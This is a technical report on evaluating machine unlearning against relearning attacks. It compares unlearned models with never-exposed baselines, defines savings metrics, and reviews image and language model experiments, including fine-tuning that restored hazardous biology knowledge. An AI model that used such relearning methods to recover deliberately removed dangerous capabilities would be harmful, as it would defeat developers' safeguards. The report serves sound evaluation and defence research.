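# Measuring resistance to relearning against a model that never saw the data

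## Three reference models and three ways to count the attacker's cost

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and it picks up whatever that writing contains. That includes some material its developer would rather keep out, such as methods for making a virus more dangerous, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts about a private person who wants them deleted. Developers can act before or after training.

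Filtering happens before training. A classifier or a word list is used to remove documents with the unwanted content from the training data, and the model trains on the rest. Unlearning starts from a finished model that did learn the content. The developer alters its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, until the model stops showing the content. Unlearning methods use two collections of text: a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should be kept. Gradient difference (GradDiff), one of the simpler methods, trains the model to do worse on the forget set while continuing to train it normally on the retain set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. Unlearning is attractive because it takes less work. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025)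 point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that filtering requires labelling all of the training data and training again from the start, while standard unlearning methods in their experiments needed labels on less than 0.01% of the data.

Either way, the finished model does badly on questions about the missing content, and the developer wants to know whether the content is gone or only hidden. A common test is the relearning attack, which means fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on a small amount of chosen data and measuring how fast the knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) note that anyone who can download the weights could do this, as could any customer of a service that fine-tunes models on request. In one experiment, they took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and fine-tuned it on excerpts with every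 sentence naming Hermione Granger removed. The model then gave her name in answer to a question about the defender of house-elves' rights, which it had failed before the attack.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case from Łucki and colleagues. RMU lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9% (guessing gives 25%). Fine-tuning on five examples, all from the retain set, raised it to 62.4%.

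Some models relearn so quickly that no reference point is needed to call it fast, but most results are harder to judge. Suppose an unlearned model recovers its old score after 200 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once using one batch of examples. Without a reference point, we can't tell whether 200 steps is many or few. Experiments also disagree widely on how far unlearning falls short of filtering, and some of that disagreement, though probably not all, comes from differences in how they measured it.

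### What to compare a relearning curve with

A relearning curve plots performance on the forget set against the resources the attacker has used. The right reference model to plot alongside it depends on what one wants to know.

Testing whether information has left the weights requires a never-exposed model, one trained like the model under test but without the data in question. Lee and colleagues call it the oracle, Feng and colleagues the retain model, and other papers the retrained model or the gold standard. This model shows how much work it takes to learn the data with no trace of it in the weights, so an unlearned model that learns it faster has most likely kept something. Under the strictest definition of unlearning, which Feng and colleagues call exact unlearning, the resulting model is equivalent to one trained only on the retain set, so it would necessarily relearn at the never-exposed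 model's speed. Equal speed in reaching one score under one attack is evidence of removal but doesn't prove it. If the attack data is harmless text that does not contain the answers, the never-exposed model should recover nothing, which is the ideal stated in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026).

A model that never saw the data is hard to obtain in practice because it requires a second training run. A model trained on filtered data can substitute for it only to the extent that the filter removed all of that data, so the choice of filter changes the baseline.

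A developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard may care less about what the weights contain than about how long the safeguard delays an attacker. The reference for measuring that delay is the unmodified model, which trained on all the data without filtering or unlearning. It already has the knowledge, so it needs zero additional steps to reach its own level, and every step the tested model needs to get there is delay that the safeguard added. Dividing by zero is impossible, so the delay has to be reported as an amount, in steps, hours or dollars, rather than as a ratio. For this measure, it doesn't matter whether the delay comes from missing knowledge or from knowledge that is present but hard to reach.

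An attacker may be able to get the same knowledge without breaking the tested model. Another model with freely downloadable weights may hold it behind a weaker safeguard or none, and some of it may be in a library. The effort an attacker needs is therefore the effort of the easiest route. If a free model of similar ability already answers the questions, a barrier of ten thousand steps on the tested model changes very little. A relearning curve does not measure how easy the other routes are, and any comparison with them goes out of date each time someone releases a new model.

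### Relearning cost and savings

The relearning cost of a model M, written C(M, τ), is the smallest budget with which fine-tuning raises the model's performance on the forget set to a target level τ. The definition uses the smallest budget because longer attacks are not always stronger. When Hu and colleagues tried to recover the titles of invented books from an unlearned model, their success rate fell once the attack ran beyond 40 steps. C is therefore measured at the point where the best attack anyone has tried first reaches τ. If no attack reaches τ within the budget tested, the researcher knows only that C is larger than that budget.

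The savings of a tested model compare its cost with that of the never-exposed model:

$$S = 1 - \frac{C(\text{tested}, \tau)}{C(\text{never-exposed}, \tau)}$$

S is the share of the never-exposed model's cost that the attacker does not have to pay.

Ebbinghaus used the same idea in his 1885 monograph *Memory* to measure what remains of a memory that no longer comes back on its own. He memorised series of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited between twenty minutes and a month, and then timed himself relearning the same series to the same standard. His measure of retention was the time he saved, as a percentage of the time the first learning had taken, excluding the recitations. He saved about half the original work after an hour, about a third after a day, and a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros (2015) obtained similar results in *Replication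 and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, from one subject who spent seventy hours on the lists.

Ebbinghaus could compare the time he took to relearn material with the time he took to learn it at first. A language model first learns a subject during a huge training run, mixed in with everything else, and nobody measures how long that takes. The never-exposed model therefore has to provide the baseline, but the two models may differ in more than the forget set.

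In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on German, switched them to French until their German accuracy fell to chance, and then trained them on German again. These models reached the target, 70% accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word, in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French. Some of that advantage could have come from starting on any other language, so the researchers also compared them with models trained on English before French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training on German specifically.

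An S near 1 means that the attacker can recover the content with almost no training. An S near 0 means that recovery takes as much training as teaching the content to a network that never saw it, as expected if the content had been removed. The speech models have values much nearer to 0, as does the language model in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou taught the model a set of invented facts, then trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten the first set. Teaching it a fact it had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates. Having once learned a fact saved about 0.69 of an update, or 18% of that, compared with a model that had seen the same names and answers but never the link between them.

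S can also fall below zero, when the tested model takes longer than the never-exposed one. Removal can't go further than complete, so something else must be hindering learning, possibly interference. Zhou also tested models that had learned a wrong answer to the same question. Their S was about −5%, though the uncertainty range included zero in two of the three training runs.

The other possible explanation is damage to the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, attacked several unlearned models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured each model's general utility and how much of the forget set it could reproduce (a higher extraction score means more). Damage accounted for most of the apparent resistance of one method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. It left a one-billion-parameter model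 with a utility score of 0.20, against 0.60 for a never-exposed model. An attack with forget-set data raised this model's extraction score to only 0.153, compared with 0.264 for the GradDiff model, but its utility was still only 0.36 afterward. When the attackers used retain data, which brought its utility back up to 0.60, its extraction score rose to 0.284, slightly above GradDiff's 0.256.

Zhou rejected one recipe for the same reason. It made the models with and without the fact behave alike, but only by badly damaging both. A low or negative S therefore means little unless we also measure what the model can still do outside the target topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes such a check. It tracks structural change both inside and outside that topic, so that a collapsed model is not mistaken for a resistant one.

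### Choices that can reverse a ranking

Even with the reference model settled, an experimenter has several decisions left, and each can change which method comes out ahead.

Take the height of the target. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, proved that savings in Ebbinghaus's sense do not depend on the standard the learner has to reach. Their proof assumes that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time, and that the learner originally stopped at the very standard he must later regain. Relearning attacks give no reason to expect either. Suppose, as a toy case, that the leftover knowledge amounts to a head start of h steps along the never-exposed model's own curve. Then

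$$S = \frac{h}{C(\text{never-exposed}, \tau)}$$

and with a head start of 60 steps, a target that costs the never-exposed model 100 steps gives S = 0.6, while a harder target that costs it 600 gives S = 0.1. The remnant in the weights is identical in both cases.

Many experiments fix the attack budget instead of picking a target. They run the attack for a set number of steps (500, in Lee and colleagues' main comparison) and compare the scores at the end. Too small a budget can make a model look more resistant than it is. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that, after ten attack examples, showed the unwanted behaviour in 2.2% and 3.3% of held-out answers over two runs. After twenty-five examples, the rate was 88.3%.

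With a fixed budget, one must also choose whether to compare models by their final level or by their gain from where they started. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, an attack with retain data took the gradient-ascent model from 0.120 to 0.331 and the GradDiff model from 0.195 to 0.380. Gradient ascent looks more resistant by final level, but GradDiff does by gain (0.184 against 0.211), because it started higher and had less room to rise. Final level seems the better measure of what the attacker ends up with, and gain of what the attack contributed, but papers handle the choice differently. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets every curve to zero at the start and plots only gain. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rescales each curve so that 0 is the model's starting point and 1 is the unmodified model's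 level, which accounts for unequal room to rise. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls gains hard to interpret across different starting accuracies and compares checkpoints that start from nearly the same one. This is probably the cleanest approach where such checkpoints exist.

The target can also move during the experiment. The natural τ is the unmodified model's score before the attack, but the attack data may improve that model too, by teaching it the test format or facts it never had. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen TOFU questions rose even in a model released before the benchmark existed. If the unmodified model scores 64% and the same fine-tuning would raise it to 70%, a tested model that levels off at 67% has fully relearned by the fixed target but still falls short of the moving one. The fixed target is appropriate when the concern is an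 attacker who needs a certain level of help from the model, regardless of how the model reaches it. The moving target comes closer to measuring whether unlearning has left a lasting handicap.

The attacker's settings also affect the result. The choice of training data can matter more than the unlearning method. In Chen and colleagues' three-billion-parameter experiments, RMU finished far below GradDiff after an attack with retain data (0.123 against 0.380), but well above it when the attacker mixed in forget-set data (0.755 against 0.553). The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, is less visible but can be just as misleading. A rate that suits one model may be too low for another, or high enough to ruin it, and the ranking then reflects the tuning. Lee and colleagues ran their attacks at several learning rates and, for each number of steps, used the one that had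 recovered the most. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, needs the same care. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed on the assumption of plain gradient descent, and reports that on the image generator Stable Diffusion its advantage over older methods largely disappeared when the attacker switched to Adam, a standard optimizer.

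### Data, steps and compute

So far, this report has mostly measured the attacker's effort in steps, because most relearning curves are plotted against steps. The number of steps is a poor measure by itself. One step may process four examples or four thousand, depending on the batch size, so halving the number of steps by doubling the batch size doesn't reduce the attacker's total processing.

An attacker's data can be measured by the number of unique examples or the number of tokens seen. The first is how many different texts the attacker had to find or write. The second (a token is a word or a piece of one) also includes repetition, since attackers usually go through their data several times. The two counts can differ widely. The attack in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* uses 40 unique examples in batches of four for 64 steps, which makes 256 presentations, or more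 than six passes over the data. The number of unique examples matters most when the material is secret or needs an expert to write it, and hardly limits attackers when the content is in any public textbook.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, and for ordinary fine-tuning of a standard language model a rule of thumb gives it as

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens seen}$$

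where the parameters are the network's weights. Running text through the network takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Compute is the unit that converts most directly into money, and the only one of these that registers the size of the model. If a model ten times larger relearns in a third of the steps, with the same batches, it looks weaker by steps and still costs the attacker more than three times as much.

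This example uses invented numbers to show how the cost units and reference models interact. One copy of a seven-billion-parameter model has unlearned a subject by method A, and another copy has unlearned it by method B. The attacker has 800 texts on the subject and trains each model on them in batches of eight, with 512 tokens per text, until it reaches the unmodified model's score.

| Model (all figures invented) | Steps | Unique examples used | Tokens seen | Compute (operations) | Savings, by steps |
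|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Method A | 40 | 320 | 0.16 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 |
| Method B | 200 | 800 | 0.82 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.5 |
| Never-exposed | 400 | 800 | 1.6 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 0 |

Method B is five times better than method A, and a paper that compared only the two could say so truthfully. Next to the never-exposed model it still spares the attacker half the cost, so a good deal of the subject has presumably stayed in the weights. Count unique examples instead and the verdict changes again. The attack on B had gone through all 800 texts by step 100 and was repeating them from then on, as was the attack on the never-exposed model, so by that count B's savings are zero and its removal looks complete. (A careful experimenter would rerun the attacks with smaller pools of text to find out how many each model really needs.)

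The attack on the never-exposed model uses the most compute of any in the table, but it takes only about three minutes on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

A method can therefore remove knowledge completely without making it slow to relearn. Suppose the never-exposed model learns some simpler content in 20 steps, and a filter caught every trace of that content. Savings are zero, yet the attacker is done in 20 steps, a tenth of what method B required and about nine seconds on the same chip. Something like this seems to happen in image classification. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) attacked classifiers that had trained without one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their accuracy on the missing class began at 0% and reached as much as 89.4% under one of the attacks. Relearning can also be slow when removal is incomplete. For a subject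 that takes a never-exposed model a million steps, savings of 0.5 would mean that much of the knowledge had survived, but the attacker would still need half a million steps.

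## Image models: comparing with a network retrained without the data

A small image classifier trains in a few hours on one graphics card, so it is practical to train the never-exposed model, which many papers on image models call the retrained model. Researchers began using relearning speed to test unlearning early in this field, and soon began to measure it against the retrained model.

### From relearn time to a ratio

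*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) set a demanding goal for unlearning. An attacker should be unable to compute anything from the altered weights that distinguishes them from the weights of a network trained without the forget set. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) gave examples of what an attacker might compute, including the time it takes to fine-tune the network on a given set of images. A short time suggests that the network has trained on those images before. This relearn time measures resistance to relearning, with the forget set itself as the attack data. Under the 2019 goal, it should equal the relearn time of the network that never saw the forget set, because either a shorter or a longer time would distinguish the two networks.

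The 2020 paper also explains why a network retrained without the forget set is a good reference. If an unlearned network gives exactly the same outputs as the retrained one, those outputs can't contain information about the forget set. The weights still might, since many different weights produce the same outputs. Golatkar and colleagues therefore don't count hiding one class from the output as forgetting. Fine-tuning acts on the weights, so it can reveal a difference that doesn't show in the outputs.

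Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, introduced a score called the anamnesis index, which builds the reference into the measurement:

$$\text{anamnesis index} = \frac{\text{relearn time of the unlearned network}}{\text{relearn time of the never-exposed network}}$$

When both relearn times are measured to the same target level, the index is one minus the savings. Chundawat and colleagues want an unlearned network to behave as if it had never seen the forget set, so they aim for an index near 1. A much lower index suggests leftover knowledge. An index of 5 is no better than 1 by this standard, although it would look like a stronger result to a researcher who considered only relearn times. They also caution that the retrained network may not be the only gold standard, because networks with very different weights can behave almost identically, so they compare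 behaviour rather than weights.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-NTK*, used a concrete stopping rule. They fine-tuned each network until its loss on the forget set, a measure of how wrong its answers are, fell below 0.05, and counted the epochs, or passes through the data. They chose 0.05 by hand, and recorded any network that had not reached it after 100 epochs as ">100". Their own unlearning method uses a linear approximation of the network to estimate the jump from the weights trained on everything to the weights trained without the forget set, and it changes only a small part of the network. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that trains on random labels for the forget set and one that pushes the loss on the forget set as high as it can. The networks had to forget one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. These are the epochs that one architecture, MobileNetV2, needed to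 relearn it, averaged over five runs:

| Images per class | Never-exposed | Fast-NTK | Random labels | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.2 |

Fast-NTK's relearning time falls from 21 epochs to 4 as the amount of data grows, and the never-exposed network shows the same fall. Without the never-exposed column, this could be mistaken for unlearning getting much worse with more data. Most of the fall occurs because an epoch contains more images when there is more data. If an epoch is one pass through the forgotten class, the never-exposed network needed a nearly constant number of image presentations in the three settings (2,120, 2,200 and 2,400). The anamnesis index for Fast-NTK would be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.83.

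With 500 images per class, the maximum-loss method has an index of 16 and ranks first in the table by relearn time alone. But its network was slow to relearn the tenth class because it could barely classify anything. Its accuracy on the nine classes it was supposed to keep was 14%, compared with 85% for the never-exposed network and 11% for guessing among nine classes.

The 100-epoch cap can also leave the index undefined. This happened on ViT-Base, a larger network of a different design, where every model passed the cap, including the one that never saw the data. A result of ">100" therefore does not show how well any of the methods worked.

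Li and colleagues also point out a weakness in their baseline. Their networks started from a backbone already trained on another image collection, which may contain information about the forgotten class. To check, they froze all of the backbone except its last layer, which they trained on all the classes. In one ViT-Base setting, accuracy on the class to be forgotten reached 99%, against 15% when the frozen layers had random weights. The retrained network probably uses the same backbone. If so, it starts with information about the class even though it was trained without the forget set. An index near 1 then shows at most that the unlearned network has lost what fine-tuning added. The ratio can't detect knowledge in the backbone, because that knowledge helps both networks learn the class faster.

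### Recovery without the forgotten images

A relearning attack that uses the forget set always teaches the model some of that data anew, as well as reviving what it had retained. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by giving the attacker few or no images from the forget set.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, and ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights. Training a network took about three hours and started from random weights, so the backbone problem does not arise. The forget set was 500 pictures of airplanes, a tenth of that class. The networks still had to recognise the other 4,500, so the experiments tested memory of particular images rather than knowledge of what an airplane is.

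The comparison depends heavily on which 500 images are chosen. A network that has never seen an ordinary picture of an airplane still classifies it correctly, because the picture resembles other airplane pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical or randomly chosen airplanes as the forget set, the never-exposed network classified nearly all of them correctly before any attack, so relearning had almost nothing to restore. They therefore chose the most atypical airplanes, using published scores of how hard each image is to predict from the rest of the data. The never-exposed network scored just under 50% on these.

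The attack fine-tuned each network for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 images from the forget set. The researchers then measured accuracy on forget-set images that the attack had not used. For a method to count as good, they required the unlearned network to score no higher on these images than the never-exposed network after the same attack.

Several methods, including SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, failed badly even when the attacker had no forget-set images. SCRUB trains a network to give different outputs from the unmodified network on the forget set and matching outputs elsewhere. Circuit Breakers pushes the network's internal activations on the forget set away from their original values. Both had lowered accuracy on the atypical airplanes to about 50%, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not change the never-exposed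 network's accuracy. SCRUB had also passed a common privacy test, in which a network's loss is used to guess whether an image was in its training data. The guesses were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the never-exposed network, where chance is 50%.

The never-exposed network rules out another explanation for this result, that ten more epochs of training on the 4,500 other airplanes simply taught the network to recognise odd ones. The never-exposed network received the same images for the same number of steps and did not improve. The two networks differed only in whether they had previously trained on the 500 missing images, so the gain must have come from something left in the weights. Savings can't be calculated exactly here, because the never-exposed network never reaches the level that the unlearned ones do.

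Two variations support this reading. In the first, the researchers drew the 500 atypical images from all ten classes. Adding 100 of them to the attack did not help the never-exposed network with the others, since learning one atypical image helps little with another. The unlearned networks again came close to 100%. In the second, the researchers replaced the retain set with test images that no network had trained on. Recovery was somewhat weaker, so training on familiar images seems to help the unlearned networks recover the forgotten ones more than training on new images of the same kind does.

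### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had barely changed the network's weights. They measured the distance between the weights before and after unlearning (the square root of the summed squared changes) and found that SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling had moved them only a little, while methods that held up better had moved them further. They also blended the weights of pairs of networks in varying proportions and tested the mixtures. Accuracy stayed high in every mixture of the unmodified network and SCRUB's, but when they blended the unmodified and never-exposed networks, it collapsed at intermediate proportions, so a barrier separates those two. This suggests that SCRUB leaves the weights so close to those of the unmodified network that ordinary training on the retain set is enough to restore what the network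 had forgotten.

A pattern across a dozen methods could have other causes, so the researchers built methods that deliberately increase the distance from the original weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards the network during unlearning for moving away from its old weights. Another method raised a barrier but moved the weights less, and it resisted the attack less well on CIFAR-10. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did, although the barrier method did well on the harder CIFAR-100.

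With Weight Distortion, accuracy on the atypical airplanes after the retain-only attack was 58.6%. If 50% is the never-exposed level and 100% is the level for the vulnerable methods, Weight Distortion closed about four-fifths of the gap. A single epoch of repair after the noise did almost as well, at 61.1%. The shorter repair matters because unlearning has no purpose if it takes as long as retraining. Weight Distortion also lowered general accuracy, and after the attack its network classified 89.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.7% for a network that unlearning had barely changed.

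The remedy did less on Imagenette, a collection of larger pictures. The table gives accuracy on atypical forget-set images, in per cent.

| Network | Before the attack | After fine-tuning on the retain set | After adding ten forget-set images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 67.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

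After the retain-only attack, Weight Distortion closes about half of the gap between SCRUB and the never-exposed network, and Weight Dist Reg closes about two-thirds. Weight Dist Reg and SCRUB looked almost equally bad before the attack but ended nearly 20 points apart, so a test without fine-tuning would not have shown this difference.

### When an unlearned generator recovers less than the baseline

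So far, unlearned networks have mostly resisted relearning less than the never-exposed network. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) reports some results where they resisted less and some where they resisted more. It tests two variational autoencoders, which are networks that turn random numbers into images. One had learned handwritten digits from MNIST and had to stop producing the digit 1, and the other had learned faces from CelebA and had to stop producing male ones. The proposed method, also called UNO, trains on the retain set while pushing the weight changes that would improve the retained images to be perpendicular to those that would improve the forgotten ones, so that training on one set does little to restore the other.

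Their attack fine-tuned each generator on 20 forget-set images for 50 steps. A separate classifier estimated the share $p$ of generated images that belonged to the forgotten class, before the attack and after it, and the score divides the change by the same change in a never-exposed generator:

$$R = \frac{|p_{50} - p_0|}{|p^{\text{never-exposed}}_{50} - p^{\text{never-exposed}}_0|}$$

$R$ compares recovery after a fixed amount of training, whereas the anamnesis index compares the amount of training needed to reach a fixed level. Higher values of $R$ therefore suggest more leftover knowledge, while higher values of the index suggest less. An $R$ above 1 is a sign that some knowledge remains. On CelebA, all four unlearned generators scored above 1, from 1.33 to 1.53. On MNIST, all six scored below 1, with gradient ascent at 0.000 and the others between 0.26 and 0.32. Mandal and Gottwald take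 the MNIST result as a sign that the digit was successfully unlearned.

That conclusion is doubtful. Complete removal would give a score near 1. Like negative savings, a score of 0.27 points to damage or interference.

The gradient-ascent generator produced no 1s after the attack because it was so damaged that its output was no longer recognisable as digits. Mandal and Gottwald measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The original digit generator scored 20.7 and the gradient-ascent one 612. UNO's generator scored 21.8 but still recovered only 0.27 of the baseline, so damaged images can't be the only reason for low recovery.

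Interference could account for the rest. Unlearning may train the network to avoid the forgotten class, and fine-tuning would have to undo that tendency before it could teach anything. One test of the maximum-loss method in *Fast-NTK*, on a small vision transformer, gives some support for this. The unlearned network still worked, with 58% accuracy on the retained classes against 68% for the never-exposed network, but it took 17 epochs to relearn the forgotten class, while the never-exposed network took 5 to learn it. Interference and leftover knowledge can also exist in the same network and partly cancel out, in which case a score of 1 or below would hide the leftover knowledge.

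The baseline may also be unusual. Each result comes from a single attack and 128 generated images, so the counts can be worked out from the published ratios. Only one set of whole numbers fits the MNIST ratios. The number of 1s rose by 111 images in the never-exposed generator and by 29 to 35 in the unlearned ones, excluding gradient ascent. Sampling variation would shift a count of 30 by about five, so the ranking among those methods means little. The gap between these counts and 111 is far too large to be sampling variation, but all the ratios share the never-exposed generator's count as their denominator. If that one generator happened to be easy to retrain, every MNIST score would fall below 1 together. The six low scores are therefore not six independent findings. Nor are the four high scores on CelebA independent, where the counts are 70 for the never-exposed generator and 93 to 107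 for the others.

Repeating the attack on several retrained generators would show how much the baseline varies. One could measure interference directly by applying UNO to a generator that never saw 1s and then running the attack. Any slowdown would have to come from the unlearning procedure.

The attack also overshot the class's normal share. About 11% of MNIST digits are 1s, but after 50 steps they made up roughly 87% of the never-exposed generator's output and around a quarter of the output of most unlearned ones. On CelebA, the original generator produced about 29% male faces, and every attacked generator, including the never-exposed one, finished well above that. If the target level is the unmodified model's share, all of these generators except the one that gradient ascent ruined had relearned the class before the attack ended. Only the full relearning curves could show which reached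 that level first.

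## Korean and multiplication: copying the outputs of a model that never learned them

Lee and colleagues trained small language models, scaled down from Google's open Gemma 2 family, with and without a forget set. The models trained without it let them test an idealised form of unlearning. They asked whether an unlearned model that behaved exactly like one that never saw the data would also relearn like one.

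### Two pairs of models

In the first pair, the forget set is Korean and the retain set is English. The unmodified model has about 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, half in each language. The never-exposed model trained only on the English half. The measure is loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. The unmodified model's loss on Korean was 3.47, roughly equivalent to guessing among 32 equally likely tokens.

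The second pair has about 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic from equations and short word problems mixed into English web text. The forget set is multiplication and division, and the retain set is addition and subtraction. The multiplications use whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there are only 400 different multiplications and, likewise, 400 different divisions. Held-out questions can therefore only repeat those 800 problems, possibly with different wording. The unmodified model answered 87% of the held-out questions correctly.

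Only the arithmetic pair is matched in total training. Both models trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens. Arithmetic made up a quarter of the unmodified model's text. Addition and subtraction made up an eighth of the never-exposed model's text, and extra English text replaced multiplication and division. In the language pair, nothing replaced the Korean text, so the never-exposed model saw half as many tokens as the unmodified model.

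A model with twice the training may learn any new text faster, whether or not it was trained on that language before. Part of a gap in relearning speed would then reflect general skill, and measured savings would be too high. Lee and colleagues could have trained their never-exposed model on a billion tokens of a third language, much as Plantinga and colleagues used English in their speech experiments. Without such a control, the arithmetic pair is better evidence of what the forget set contributed.

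### Equal outputs, unequal relearning

Ordinary unlearning methods don't make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget set. If a model spread its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, its loss would be about 12.5. GradDiff pushed the loss on Korean above 30 at every learning rate tried, which means that the model was confidently wrong. Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt), a method that trains the model towards even probabilities on forget-set text, took the loss to 12.4. One could blame the fast relearning of such models on crude unlearning. The central experiment removes that explanation by giving the unmodified model the right behaviour to copy:

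1. Run the never-exposed model on a mixture of retain-set and forget-set text, and record the probability it gives to every possible next token.
2. Train the unmodified model to give the same probabilities on the same text. Call the result the exposed copy.
3. Do the same with a network of the same design that starts from random weights. Call the result the fresh copy.
4. Fine-tune both copies and the never-exposed model on the forget set for 500 steps, and compare their relearning curves.

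The training in steps 2 and 3 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the never-exposed model assigns to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability that the copy assigns to it. $D$ is zero only when $p(v) = q(v)$ for every token.

The divergence fell to nearly zero for both copies in both settings. Under the attack, however, the exposed copy recovered Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the never-exposed model learned them, while the fresh copy learned them at about the same speed as the never-exposed model.

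Strictly speaking, the fresh copy did see the data, because its training text included Korean and solved multiplications. But it was trained only to match the predictions of a model that had learned neither Korean nor multiplication. Processing a great deal of Korean this way apparently did almost nothing to help it learn the language later.

The fresh copy also helps with the problem of unequal training. By the time of the attack, the three models had gone through very different amounts (the language figures for copying assume one pass over the full mixture):

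| Model under attack | Language setting | Arithmetic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 1 billion tokens | 1,000 steps |
| Fresh copy | about 2 billion tokens, all copying | 1,000 steps, all copying |
| Exposed copy | about 2 billion tokens, then about 2 billion of copying | 1,000 steps, then 1,000 of copying |

So the arithmetic match holds for the original pair, but the exposed copy has had twice the training of the model it is compared with. In the language setting, the fresh copy had about twice the never-exposed model's training and relearned no faster to speak of. Extra training alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a large gap, though it may account for some of it. A cleaner control would take a second never-exposed model, trained from a different random start, through the copying stage as well. (The first can't copy itself, since it would have nothing to learn.)

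Two models can therefore behave the same before an attack and resist it differently. A developer who tested the two copies on questions in Korean, or on multiplication problems, would score them the same. Golatkar and colleagues made the theoretical point in 2020 that different weights can produce the same outputs, and Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* adds recent support from language models. Among its matched checkpoints, those unlearned with the paper's method, MCU, scored lower after the attack than those without it, on both datasets. The comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the data, so it shows unequal resistance but not whether either version had lost the knowledge.

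*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of Lee's team, offers an explanation. Training builds structure that is useful for prediction, and the same weights support Korean and many other abilities. Copying another model's outputs can disconnect that structure from the model's own outputs without removing it, so the attacker's fine-tuning only has to reconnect it. The fresh copy never built the structure, so its attacker has to start from scratch.

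The author suspects that no method that takes little compute will ever remove knowledge robustly from a finished model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only one way of altering a model, training on outputs. Its failure doesn't show whether a method aimed directly at the weights would also fail. The author allows for an exception in models trained from the start to confine a chosen subject to a small set of weights.

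### The worst of ten attacks

To keep a poor learning rate from deciding the comparison, Lee and colleagues ran each attack at ten rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and tested the model every five steps. At each test they took the best result that any of the ten had achieved:

$$P^{*}(t) = \max_{\eta}\, P_{\eta}(t)$$

where $P_\eta(t)$ is performance on the forget set after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. (For Korean, where lower loss is better, the maximum becomes a minimum.)

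The curve of $P^*$ combines results from different attacks, since one rate may be ahead after 20 steps and another after 400. An attacker would have to run all ten attacks to be sure of reaching every point on it. This pessimism is sensible for a developer, because an attacker may guess the right rate or find it on a similar model.

The attack also needs to be well tuned for the never-exposed model, or that baseline will look slower than it is and savings will be too high. Here every model was attacked at all ten learning rates. The exposed copy relearned faster at each rate, so its weakness doesn't depend on how one combines the curves.

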